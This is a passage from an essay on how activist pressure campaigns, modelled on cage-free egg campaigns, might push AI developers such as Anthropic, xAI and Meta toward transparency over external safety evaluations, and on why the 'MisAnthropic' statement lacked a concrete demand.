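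The method is more likely to work when a change is easy for a company to make and the public can verify it. Eggs are a small part of a restaurant's costs, and an inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage. Stopping work on self-improving AI would cost a developer far more, and outsiders could not easily check that it had stopped. A campaign could instead ask Anthropic to drop its right to approve SecureBio's reports, or ask xAI to answer the Index's survey.

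Animal-welfare groups also put much of their pressure on restaurants and supermarkets rather than on egg farmers. An AI campaign could similarly ask banks, hospitals and universities to buy only from developers that let evaluators publish freely. These customers have their own reputations to protect, and most can choose between several good models.

The "MisAnthropic" statement, by contrast, made no concrete request of investors, as Exame noted, and named no change that would satisfy the people who signed it. Signatories who disagree about whether AI should speed up or slow down might have struggled to agree on one. But a company has little reason to concede anything if it expects the same criticism whatever it does.

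McDonnell and King's research suggests that companies with good reputations are more likely to respond to campaigns, so campaigners may be drawn to Anthropic. However, pressing only Anthropic may give Meta and xAI an advantage and teach every developer that making safety promises attracts pressure. Campaigners could reduce this risk by making the same request of all five incumbents at once and publishing which of them agree.
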